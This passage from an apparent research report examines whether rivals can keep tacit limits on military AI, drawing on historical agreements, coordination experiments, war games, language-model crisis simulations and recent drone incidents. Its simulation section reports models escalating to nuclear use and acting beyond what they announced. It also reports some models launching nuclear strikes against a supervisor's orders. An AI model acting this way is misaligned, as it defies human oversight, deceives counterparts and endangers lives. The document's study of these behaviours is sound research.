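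She supports her case with reasoning and examples but does not compare how long each kind of agreement lasted. The nuclear pledges of 1991, which either side could reverse without notice, fit her argument well. But the Biological Weapons Convention is binding and also lacks verification. Legal force probably matters less than the inspections, complaint procedures and terms for withdrawal that often come with it.

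The political scientist James Morrow provides better evidence on reciprocity in his study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Lamberth and Scharre cite it in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, the 2023 journal version of their survey. Morrow found that a violation of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Treaties helped enemies settle which limits they were keeping. Democracies were somewhat more likely to keep obeying a treaty after an opponent had broken it, which suggests that legal commitments have some force of their own.

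In the Second World War, the British raid on Mönchengladbach and several gas incidents brought no response in kind, which seems to conflict with Morrow's finding. These were isolated events that commanders could blame on accident or local initiative, whereas a comparison of whole wars is more likely to pick up repeated violations. Retaliation may be nearly certain once a state decides that its enemy has abandoned a limit, but a single breach often leaves the state unsure whether the enemy has done so.

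### When military technology looks civilian

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* tests a narrower explanation on a more systematic set of cases. They listed 24 technologies that modern states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. To avoid missing obvious cases, they checked the list against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and against histories of failed negotiations. Some technologies changed over time, so they studied 29 episodes.

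They rated each technology on two variables, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on how the technology looks, how factories make it, where armed forces deploy it and how fast a state could convert the civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy.

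The variables matter because inspection can expose secrets as well as cheating, the problem Coe and Vaynman identified. Inspectors have to look more closely when the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, and they learn about much more than the weapon in question when the technology is widely used.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles after 1970. Both led to agreements. | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft. Many led to agreements, with no inspectors or with restricted inspections. |
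| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Three led to agreements, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and satellites since 1970. The only agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention. |

Long-range rockets are the most persuasive case because the technology changed while the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American intelligence could now tell them apart, and the United States dropped its demand for inspectors during the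 talks that limited missile launchers.

Reconnaissance satellites had also improved, and the Soviet Union had caught up in missile numbers, which made a freeze more acceptable to Moscow. Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that stressed the physical differences between the rockets. The estimate supports their explanation but does not rule out the others.

Technologies that have many uses, and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, fall into what has been called a "dead zone" for arms control. Satellites entered it in the 1970s. The superpowers failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits to anti-satellite weapons, partly because any spacecraft that could approach a satellite to repair it could also damage it. The Soviet Union wanted the limits to cover the American space shuttle, and the United States refused.

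Yet for part of the same decade, both superpowers refrained from testing these weapons against satellites. Vaynman and Volpe count the 1980s as a failure to agree, while CNAS counts the same period as a success for tacit restraint, because they are measuring different things. In the dead zone, negotiated limits on what states possess rarely succeed, but rivals may still refrain from conduct that both can see.

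### Where the uses of AI fall

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to land in the dead zone because its purpose is hidden in the code and armies and companies will use it for almost everything. This forecast goes beyond their data. They left out technologies, such as electricity, that only improve other weapons, and much military AI is of this kind. They also noted that states may have little wish to limit such technologies, so the lack of past agreements does not show that agreement was impossible.

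AI also has too many uses for a single rating, so the next table applies their two questions to each main military use.

| Use of AI | Easy to tell from civilian technology? | In wide use? | What else affects a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting advice | No, companies analyse images with similar software | Yes | A rival sees the strike but not the advice behind it |
| Cyber operations | No | Yes | Victims may find traces of an attack |
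| Autonomous weapons | Missiles yes, small drones often no | Varies | A rival cannot see whether a person approved the attack |
| Uncrewed ships and aircraft | Large armed ones yes, small ones often no | Yes | A rival can see how they move |
| Nuclear command | Mostly yes | No | Inspectors might learn how to disable it |

Targeting advice and cyber operations belong in the dead zone. Autonomous weapons show a gap in the theory. An anti-ship missile is easy to tell from a civilian product, but that does not help with a limit on autonomy, which would have to separate missiles that choose their own targets from missiles that do not, when both are military.

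Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accept inspections of specialised technology because inspectors learn little about the rest of the armed forces. This is reasonable for a uranium enrichment plant but works less well for nuclear command systems. These are also specialised, but a rival who understood a country's system might be able to stop it from retaliating at all. States would probably refuse inspections of these systems more firmly than inspections of many technologies in wide use.

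Uncrewed ships and large aircraft have the best prospects, mainly because their conduct is visible. Vaynman and Volpe similarly recommend that states manage behaviour where they cannot limit capabilities. They acknowledge that a state would then discover a violation only after the harm was done. Late discovery may be tolerable when a ship sails too close, but much less so after a cyberattack on a nuclear command system.

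### What makes a ceasefire last

The contents of an agreement may matter a great deal even if its legal form matters little. In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna (2003) compared a few dozen ceasefires between states since the Second World War to find out why some collapse within days while others hold for years. Ceasefires are useful for judging informal agreements because they are often explicit and detailed without being ratified treaties.

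Fortna used hazard analysis, a statistical method for estimating the risk that a peace that has held so far will break down next. The method can include ceasefires that were still holding when the study ended, whereas a simple average of ceasefire lengths would misrepresent them.

The obvious objection is that detailed agreements are a symptom of peace. Two states that have already decided to stop fighting might find it easy to sign a long document, and the peace would have lasted without it. *Scraps of Paper?* addresses this by controlling for conditions that affect the chance of another war, including how decisive the victory was, how much the war cost and how strong the two sides were. Stronger agreements still went with longer peace. The terms that mattered included:

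- demilitarized zones, which keep the armies apart;
- peacekeepers;
- explicit guarantees from an outside power;
- joint commissions, where the two sides settle disputes.

Fortna also found that states usually put more effort into an agreement when peace was harder to keep. That strengthens her result, because if strong agreements mostly follow the worst wars, a simple comparison would understate their effect. But statistical controls can't measure what leaders privately intended, so some of the effect may still reflect their wish for peace rather than the agreements themselves.

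The Korean armistice of 1953 combined several of these terms. Military commanders signed it, and it created a demilitarized zone and a joint commission. It also let inspectors count incoming weapons, but only at designated ports. The inspections soon broke down and no peace treaty followed, yet full-scale war has not resumed, surely partly because American troops stayed in South Korea.

Fortna's results fit the individual cases well. INCSEA's annual review served much the same purpose as a joint commission, while the 2025 pause in Russian and Ukrainian energy strikes had no agreed body to judge accusations. A tacit agreement cannot set up a commission or name a guarantor, which is a real disadvantage. Negotiators can agree on these terms without writing a treaty, but only some of them would work for AI. Peacekeepers can watch a strip of land, and two navies can review a near-collision, but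 neither could tell from outside whether a targeting program had followed its limits.

### When governments change

The comparisons so far treat each state as a single actor with fixed interests. Vaynman drops that assumption in *Enemies in Agreement* and argues that political upheaval can make arms control possible. One plausible reason is that a government that can no longer predict its rival has more to gain from a deal that limits the danger and provides information.

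If rivals are playing a repeated game, political upheaval may weaken deals that already exist. A new leader may not value the old bargain, and if each side expects the other to drop it, both have less reason to keep it. Upheaval might therefore help rivals reach an agreement but also make it harder to sustain.

The informal cases give some support to both ideas. George H. W. Bush announced his nuclear withdrawals a month after a failed coup in Moscow. But there was no further round of parallel cuts in fissile material after Khrushchev fell, and the 2015 hacking pledge broke down after Barack Obama left office.

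Leaders change so often that examples are easy to find on either side. American presidents serve four or eight years, so almost any agreement with Washington comes within a few years of a new president. A fair test has to include the many changes of leader after which nothing happened.

### Gaps in the record

A similar problem affects tacit agreements. Suppose that rivals try 100 unspoken limits and 20 of them last. If historians notice half of those that last but only one in twenty of those that fail, they will record 10 successes and 4 failures, and the success rate will appear to be 71% instead of 20%. Historians could also overcount failures, because a dramatic collapse, such as that of the bombing limits in 1940, attracts more attention than years in which nothing happened, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

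Failures to agree are somewhat easier to find when governments opened talks. Vaynman and Volpe could count the anti-satellite negotiations because officials left records of them. An idea that a defence ministry rejected before mentioning it to a rival may leave no trace outside a closed archive, so even a careful list of failures will mostly contain proposals that seemed promising enough to discuss.

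High compliance can also be misleading. In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often keep agreements because the agreements require little beyond what they would have done anyway. This may be true of several successes CNAS lists, including the bans on weapons on the moon, in Antarctica and on the seabed. CNAS itself says such bans succeeded only where the weapons had low military value. The pledges that the superpowers matched without inspection may also have required little of them.

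States' reasons for agreeing are just as hard to code. The survey's table lists "maintain strategic stability" as the motive for many Cold War treaties. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that this cannot fully explain why the superpowers negotiated. In his account, they also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of the world, because both feared that such challenges could lead to war between them. If he is right, some of these treaties are weaker evidence for limits on AI, which many more countries and companies can develop.

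Researchers can disagree about whether an agreement worked. CNAS classifies the Biological Weapons Convention as generally successful with some exceptions, while Vaynman and Volpe treat it as flawed because nobody could verify compliance. The convention looks like a success at preventing use, since no party has openly used biological weapons in war, but the secret Soviet programme makes it a serious failure at preventing possession. Anyone who later classifies a limit on military AI will also have to choose whether to judge it by use or possession, and will have less chance of learning what a state secretly kept.

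## Laboratory games, war games and simulations

Experiments fill some of these gaps because a researcher can set up the situation, record every attempt and change one feature at a time. Students have played games from bargaining theory for small sums of money, and officers and officials have acted out crises involving drones. Since 2024, researchers have also given the role of national leaders to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. None of these players faces a real war, so the results are better evidence of how restraint works than of how often governments will manage it.

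### Matching a stranger's answer

Schelling's tests of focal points were informal. In *The Nature of Salience* (1994), Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden ran a controlled version with 178 people in Britain. They asked 88 of them to answer a series of questions however they liked. The other 90 answered the same questions but gained only when their answer matched an unknown partner's.

| Question | Most common answer when picking freely | Most common answer when trying to match |
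|---|---|---|
| Name a year | 1971 (8%) | 1990 (61%) |
| Name a day of the year | 25 December (6%) | 25 December (44%) |
| Name a number | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) |
| Name a colour | Blue (39%) | Red (59%) |

People trying to match a partner's answer did more than name their own favourites. Most people who picked a colour freely preferred blue to red, but those trying to match chose red, presumably because they expected their partner to think of it too. Even so, only 61% of those trying to match on a year named 1990, then the current year, so two strangers would both have named it only about 37% of the time. Governments usually get more than one try and can watch each other between tries.

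Matching is harder when the players want different things. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) found that players often matched on a prominent label when both earned the same from it. When each label paid one player slightly more than the other, they failed to match much more often. This result narrows Schelling's claim, since his river puzzle had suggested that people would accept an obvious line even on poor terms. It also fits the naval war of 1939, when the limit on submarines favoured Britain and was the first of the three limits to fail.

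Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, had more than 1,000 people, mostly from India and the United States, play coordination games online. Players predicted their partners' choices better, and coordinated more often, when both came from the same country. American and Chinese officers may likewise disagree about which limit on military AI is the obvious one, which gives their governments a reason to state it explicitly.

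### Moves that go wrong

Once the parties have found a limit, accidents will make it look as if someone has broken it. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), by Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber, studied this problem by having 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round the game had a seven-in-eight chance of continuing, so it lasted eight rounds on average. In the main versions, the computer reversed one move in eight. Players knew the error rate but saw only their partner's final move, not the one the partner had chosen.

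At that rate, only about 12% of pairs would get through eight rounds without a reversed move. A player who permanently punished the first defection would usually be punishing a mistake, or would soon suffer for one.

The researchers also varied how much a player's cooperation benefited the partner. Players cooperated in about a third of their moves when the benefit was one and a half times the cost of cooperating, and in about 60% when it was two and a half or four times the cost. In the versions where cooperation could be profitable, the successful players were lenient, meaning that they did not punish a first defection. Many were also forgiving, and went back to cooperating after punishing someone. They earned more than people who always defected.

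This result is more encouraging than the calculations based on permanent retaliation. But the players knew exactly how often errors happened. A government that sees a drone cross a line doesn't know the error rate, and a rival that wants to cheat has a reason to exaggerate how often its machines malfunction.

In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod used computer tournaments to compare ways of handling errors. They took 63 strategies from one of Axelrod's earlier tournaments, added several new ones and gave every move a 1% chance of going wrong. Tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, copes badly with errors because a single one leaves two players using it retaliating in turn. Over a long enough game they cooperate only half the time, however rare the errors are.

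Wu and Axelrod tested two versions of tit for tat designed to cope with accidental defections. Generous tit for tat leaves about one defection in ten unpunished. By a simple calculation, this raises cooperation between two such players from 50% to about 92%, but it also lets a persistent cheater get away with one defection in ten. Contrite tit for tat does not retaliate when the opponent punishes it for an accidental defection. Generosity did very well against strategies that made no allowance for errors. Contrition did better once the other strategies had adapted, and a cheater could not exploit it.

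Contrition works only if both sides agree who made the mistake. In these tournaments the errors changed the moves themselves, so both players saw the same accidental defection. Contrition would not help when a radar crew mistakes a harmless change of course for an attack, because the other side has done nothing wrong.

### Osgood's steps against a programmed opponent

Cooperation can also fail to start because the two sides are already hostile. Svenn Lindskold, an American psychologist, tested Charles Osgood's graduated steps on this problem in the 1970s and 1980s. His participants, mostly students, played a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent whose moves the experimenter had fixed in advance. After a stretch of hostile play, the opponent announced a cooperative move, carried it out and kept inviting the participant to respond. In a 1978 study with Michael Collins, this approach drew more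 cooperation than either copying the participant's last move or cooperating half the time regardless of the participant's moves.

Unlike a historian studying Kennedy's 1963 speech, Lindskold could give every participant the same hostile history and change only what came next.

The experiments are less informative about the risk of making the first move. The programmed opponent always did what it announced, the hostility had lasted only minutes, and participants risked little by trusting it. Lindskold also tested how people respond to such a strategy, so the results don't show whether a suspicious government would be willing to follow one.

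### Losing a drone instead of a crew

War games put people with relevant experience in a more realistic situation. Players, usually in teams, receive a scenario, decide what their government would do and then learn the consequences.

For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran experimental war games in which teams of national security professionals responded to crises involving either drones or crewed aircraft. Players were more willing to endanger and attack drones than crewed aircraft, but they retaliated less when they lost a drone. Lin-Greenberg calls this pattern "remote-controlled restraint".

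Whether using drones instead of crewed aircraft makes fighting more likely depends on how much more often drones are attacked and how much less often those attacks lead to fighting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state attacks a crewed aircraft in 1 crisis out of 100, and that half of these attacks lead to fighting. If it attacks drones in 10 crises out of 100, and a tenth of those attacks lead to fighting, the chance of fighting doubles from 0.5% to 1%, even though each attack is only a fifth as likely to lead to fighting. War games involve too few teams to estimate such rates.

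A different danger appeared in a game run by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). The game simulated a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides relied heavily on autonomous military systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much freedom they gave their machines to show resolve, much as a government might put its forces on alert. A rival could easily miss such a signal because it sees the machine but not its settings. The game shows that unintended escalation is possible, but a single game cannot establish that it is likely.

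*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a war game about cyberattacks on nuclear command, with 580 players. The greater danger came from teams that trusted their own cyber weapons, because they attacked the other side's nuclear forces more aggressively. Teams that feared their own systems were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, but some delegated launch authority or automated it. A government might therefore be most tempted to break a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch when it fears that an attack could cut its leaders off from their forces.

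### What players did with rules for uncrewed systems

CNAS tested possible rules for uncrewed systems in an exercise with the Hoover Institution at Stanford. Jacquelyn Schneider, who led the 580-player study, ran the exercise. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, a participant's account, describes the scenario. In 2030, China is holding live-fire drills around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and the United States sends ships and aircraft to support the Philippines. China and the United States both have many autonomous systems in the area. Participants split into groups and considered how the crisis would unfold depending on which rules the two countries had adopted beforehand.

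The results gave little reason to expect the rules to hold in a serious crisis. Thomas Shugart, the retired submarine commander who drafted them, acknowledged in *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) that they might be ineffective in such a crisis. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) explains that either side might set them aside to use drones as a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. A government could destroy a drone to show that it was serious without killing anyone.

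If losing a machine provokes little anger, as Lin-Greenberg's result suggests, attacking one is a low-risk way to send a message, and a rule that protects machines removes that option. Shugart thinks such attacks could work as a pressure-release valve. That depends on both sides seeing the attack as a limited warning, and he also argues that a US-China crisis would give each side strong reasons to strike first. A commander whose surveillance drones start disappearing might reasonably suspect a larger attack is coming.

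The participants still concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules, even if China refused or broke them, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. Shugart told the outlet that the United States would probably program its machines to follow them in any case, and that predictable American behaviour would at least remove one source of accidents. Both are good reasons to adopt the rules, but neither depends on reciprocity.

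Founders Pledge, which advises donors and helped fund the project, lists American policymakers, military officers, diplomatic experts, academics and AI specialists among the participants, but no Chinese officials. The exercise can therefore show how outside experts expect Beijing to treat such rules, but Chinese commanders may treat them quite differently.

### Language models as national leaders

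Games with human players are slow and expensive to repeat, whereas language models can play thousands of rounds cheaply. Armed forces are also already exploring the use of these models as advisers, so the models' behaviour matters even where it differs from that of people.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight fictional nations interacting over 14 turns. In each simulation, a single model ran all eight nations, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes models follow instructions and avoid harm. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The nations they ran tended to build up arms against one another and, in rare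 cases, used nuclear weapons. Most of the models escalated even when the simulation began without a conflict.

Those models are now several generations old. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 later ones, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and o1. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that some of these launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

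The most detailed simulation is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

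Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use against forces in the disputed area, featured in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the other's homeland. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, which the simulation escalated to represent an accident. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

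Actions matched announcements about 70% of the time. Claude's matched 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but most of its actions in the nuclear range went further than it had announced. Its record of keeping small promises in these games was a poor guide to what it would do when more was at stake, whereas Schelling hoped that small bargains would build the trust needed for large ones.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. The scoring partly explains this, because the side that took the more severe action gained territory and a large enough lead won the game. A model that held back while its opponent escalated therefore usually lost territory. Real crises sometimes reward escalation too, but a simulation with that reward built into its rules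 can't show that models would escalate without it.

GPT-5.2 held back in games without a deadline, even when it was losing. Two copies played each other for 40 turns without either using a nuclear weapon. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from the effect of the scenarios' storylines.

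*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game to isolate the effect of a deadline. In each round, players either attacked or did nothing, and the first attack ended the game. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model played 320 games under four sets of conditions.

| Conditions | Games with an attack, out of 80 | Average peaceful rounds before an attack |
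|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 52 | 0.02 |
| Two players, unknown length, public messages | 34 | 0.03 |
| Three players, unknown length | 65 | 0.5 |
| Two players, told there are ten rounds | 80 | 1.7 |

The last row matches the theory that nobody has a reason to hold back in a final round, so nobody has one in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The third row suggests that restraint gets harder as more countries acquire a technology, which matters for software that spreads easily.

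The fall from 52 attacks to 34 is weaker evidence for hotlines than it appears, because nearly all the attacks came in the first round, before players could read each other's messages. Most of the fall must therefore reflect the instructions, which told players that they would be able to communicate. The game is also a poor test of tacit agreements, which depend on the victim being able to respond, because an attack ended the game at once.

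### One model, very different answers

How a researcher frames the problem may matter more than which model is tested. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision, presented as an academic game. Each model advised a country that could win at once with a nuclear strike on an opponent unable to retaliate, and whose leaders, according to the prompt, expected it to win. Touchent ran each version 30 times.

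With an English prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when its country was losing and never when its country was level or ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when its country was already winning. Using the same prompt in Japanese reduced that rate to zero, while adding an instruction to write out all its analysis in English raised it to 93%. Officials who tested such a model in one language could badly misjudge how it would behave in another.

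*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested the policy advice that AI models give. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions about 151 expert-written scenarios on behalf of real countries, giving about 380,000 answers in all. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of answers. The models recommended threatening nuclear force in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

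GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies of nuclear decisions, so its results show how much depends on the design.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real country in a crisis, by multiple choice | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a country through a long crisis with no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Lead a country through a crisis with a deadline | 100% of games |
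| Touchent | Make one final move, in English, with no possible retaliation | 100% of runs |

A long game offers more chances to use a weapon than a single question does, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But the extra chances cannot explain a difference between almost never and always. None of these studies alone shows that GPT-5.2 is cautious or aggressive in general, and newer models may behave differently.

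Jensen and colleagues also asked the models whether countries should cooperate with agreements to limit nuclear weapons or their spread. GLM-4.7 declined to cooperate in 72% of answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 69%, while ERNIE 4.5 cooperated in 59% and GPT-5.2 in 56%. Models that were cautious in a crisis did not necessarily favor arms control. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using nuclear weapons, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

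These refusals may partly reflect the fact that models could only choose whether or not to cooperate. In a small rerun, the researchers added a "none of the above" option that let models propose an alternative. Models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and each time they proposed conditional cooperation. Reciprocal restraint is conditional cooperation, so the main results probably understate how often these models would recommend it.

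The models' advice was also inconsistent. When the researchers put the same crisis question to a model five times, all five answers matched for only 43% of questions. For 24% of questions, the model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often on behalf of North Korea (31% of answers) than on behalf of the United States (10%), though some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy.

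### How far the results carry over to governments

Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to people, so nobody knows whether human advisers would recommend nuclear threats more or less often than the models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with earlier language models in a fictional US-China crisis. The experts and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their answers changed significantly when the scenario changed. Agreement on average is not enough to justify using models as substitutes for governments, because restraint often depends on how leaders react to one unusual event.

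Laboratory games give the best evidence about causes. If players who can't tell accidents from betrayals do better when they let a first offence pass, political events such as détente or a change of leader are unlikely to explain the result. But a student who lets an offence pass loses a few cents, while a navy could lose a ship. Letting a first offence pass is therefore best suited to small, frequent incidents, such as a drone straying across a line, and much less suited to a possible attack on nuclear forces.

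Professional war games capture more of what officials worry about than laboratory games do, including allies, reputations and military plans. But players still know that nobody will die, and some may escalate just to explore an interesting crisis. When war games disagree with the historical record, the record should usually carry more weight. Where there is no record, as with large fleets of autonomous ships, war games are among the few sources available.

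Model simulations are evidence of how models advise or act, but only weak evidence of how leaders would, since leaders have voters, careers and families to think of. The simulations would matter most if both sides in a crisis relied on models for advice. A model whose recommendations change with a deadline or a choice of language could undermine a tacit limit even if both governments wanted to keep it.

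None of these experiments required players to keep a limit over many rounds while seeing each other's conduct but not each other's software, which is the central difficulty with military AI. Researchers could run such a game with officers from several countries and vary whether the players have agreed-upon rules, a channel for explanations, or neither.

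## Encounters with uncrewed machines and the use of AI in recent wars

In war games, players attacked drones more readily than crewed aircraft but retaliated less when they lost a drone. Between 2016 and 2023, China, Iran and Russia each seized or brought down an uncrewed American vehicle, and the United States did not respond to any of these incidents with a military strike. The incidents are evidence about the effect of having no crew aboard more than about the effect of AI, because the first vehicle followed a pre-programmed route and operators on the ground controlled the other two.

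### The glider that China took and gave back

On 15 December 2016 the Bowditch, a US Navy survey ship, was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese submarine rescue ship launched a small boat and took one of the gliders, according to Cronk, in *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*. The two ships were within about 500 yards of each other. The Americans had some small arms, but nobody fired. CBS News' *U.S. underwater drone seized by China, Pentagon says* reported that the Chinese crew's only reply by radio was that they were returning to normal operations. The glider was worth about $150,000.

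Four days later, a Chinese ship returned the glider near the same spot. The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel", meaning that no other state may seize it (U.S. Department of Defense, *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook*, 2016). The Pentagon also promised to raise any further findings through the 1998 maritime agreement with China. Beijing replied that persistent American surveillance had caused the incident (Zhang, *US criticism of drone retrieval 'unreasonable'*, 2016).

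Fravel (2016), in *The Implications of China's Seizure of a U.S. Navy Drone*, judged the seizure a purely political act, not an attempt to enforce a reading of maritime law. Bonnie Glaser, an American specialist on China, told CBS News that it was probably a signal to Donald Trump, who was about to take office. Because the glider was uncrewed, China could send such a signal without holding anyone, whereas it had held 24 Americans for 11 days after the 2001 collision near Hainan.

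### The strike that Trump called off

On 20 June 2019, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down an American RQ-4, a large surveillance drone that costs more than $100 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered Iranian airspace. An American general said it was about 34 kilometres from the nearest Iranian land, in a statement collected by the United States Institute of Peace. National airspace normally ends about 22 kilometres from the coast.

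The United States prepared to hit three sites in Iran. Trump said he stopped the attack ten minutes beforehand because a general had told him it would kill 150 people, which he called "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". On the day of the shootdown, he had said that having a person aboard would have made "a big, big difference".

His account has some weak points. He later said he had never given final approval, and The War Zone's *Here’s Everything We Know About The U.S. Strikes On Iran* casts doubt on the claim that nobody had mentioned casualties earlier. He also suspected that an Iranian officer had acted by mistake, which gave him a second reason to hold back. He still responded by adding sanctions, and American officials told reporters that the United States had carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military computers.

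Iran said it had made a similar choice. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, claimed that an American P-8 patrol plane with 35 people aboard had also entered Iranian airspace, and that his men had spared it. A P-8 does not carry 35 people, but an American official confirmed that a P-8 was in the area. The War Zone concluded from Pentagon images that it was slightly closer to Iran than the drone was, but still in international airspace.

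Both governments therefore said that the presence of a crew made the difference. This is a limit of kind rather than of degree, as "no gas" was. But each government described its restraint only afterwards, and neither said that it depended on what the other did, so this is weak evidence of a tacit agreement.

### The MQ-9 collision and the gap in INCSEA

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 surveillance drone in international airspace over the Black Sea. They dumped fuel on it and flew in front of it several times before one struck its propeller, according to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023). The operators had to bring it down in the sea. The Maritime Executive reported that Russia's defence ministry denied any contact. On 16 March the United States released video from the drone's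 camera. Russia also said the drone had crossed "temporary boundaries" it had set for its war in Ukraine, a claim a legal scholar examined for The Conversation. A state can warn others about such a zone but cannot close international airspace to them.

The pilot may not have meant to hit the drone. An American general said the manoeuvre nearly caused both aircraft to crash. But Russia's defence minister gave the pilots awards within days, so Moscow at least approved of the result.

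Shugart argues that the same conduct towards a crewed aircraft would have violated INCSEA. The agreement's rule on approaching the other side's aircraft covers only crewed ones. That limit excluded very little in 1972, but by 2023 it excluded a $32 million aircraft that the United States was flying regularly near a war.

More recent rules have similar gaps. Shugart finds that the 2014 US-China memorandum on encounters and the multinational code for naval encounters both appear to exclude uncrewed warships. The memorandum discourages crews from shining lasers at people but does not address blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. It also forbids either side to salvage the other's military vessels without consent, which would have covered what happened to the glider if the glider had counted as a vessel. *From technology to law* explains that lawyers disagree on what "manned"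 means for craft at sea.

Such gaps make reactions harder to predict. CGSR (2025), a report from the research centre of an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warns that a state may interfere with an uncrewed vessel, misjudge how far its owner will go in response, and set off a fight that neither side expected.

Extending INCSEA to drones would have given Washington a specific rule to cite and, if the annual reviews had still been taking place, a forum for complaints. It might not have changed what the Russian pilots did, because Russian aircraft had been making dangerous passes at crewed American ships and planes since 2014, even though the rule plainly applied to those encounters.

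### Shootdowns in Europe and the Gulf since 2025

Drones from the war in Ukraine have repeatedly crossed into NATO countries, which have started to shoot them down. Poland was the first to do so, in September 2025. *NATO Fighter Jets Shoot Down Drone In Lithuanian Airspace* (Weeks, 2026) lists later shootdowns of Ukrainian drones over Estonia and Latvia. In July 2026 Romania shot down three drones in one weekend, showed the Russian ambassador the fragments and expelled a Russian diplomat (Weeks, *Romania Starts Shooting Down Stray Drones From Ukraine War*, 2026). Italian jets on NATO duty destroyed another drone over Lithuania in September.

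None of these shootdowns led to fighting between Russia and NATO. Moscow has generally denied sending drones into NATO countries on purpose, which makes it awkward to protest when NATO destroys one. The Ukrainian cases show how easily a government could blame the wrong country, since a drone has no crew to question.

Some flights were probably deliberate. *Russia waged a drone campaign in Europe* (Burrows, 2026) describes a report that Russia had likely launched drones from "shadow ships" to watch military sites and test air defences. If so, Russia used drones for probes that would have been much riskier with crewed aircraft.

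Attacks involving machines had harsher consequences in the Gulf, where the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran in February 2026. A shaky ceasefire began in April. On 5 June American forces shot down four Iranian drones heading for the Strait of Hormuz and then struck radar sites (Associated Press, *US shoots down Iranian drones near Hormuz, launches retaliatory radar strikes*, 2026). Four days later an American helicopter went down near Oman. A US official blamed an Iranian attack drone, and the United States bombed Iran the same day, although both crew members had survived and Trump said the incident "wasn't a big deal" (Stewart, Gebeily and Ramadan, *US launches new strikes on Iran after helicopter downed*, 2026). Later that month the United States struck again after an Iranian drone hit a cargo ship.

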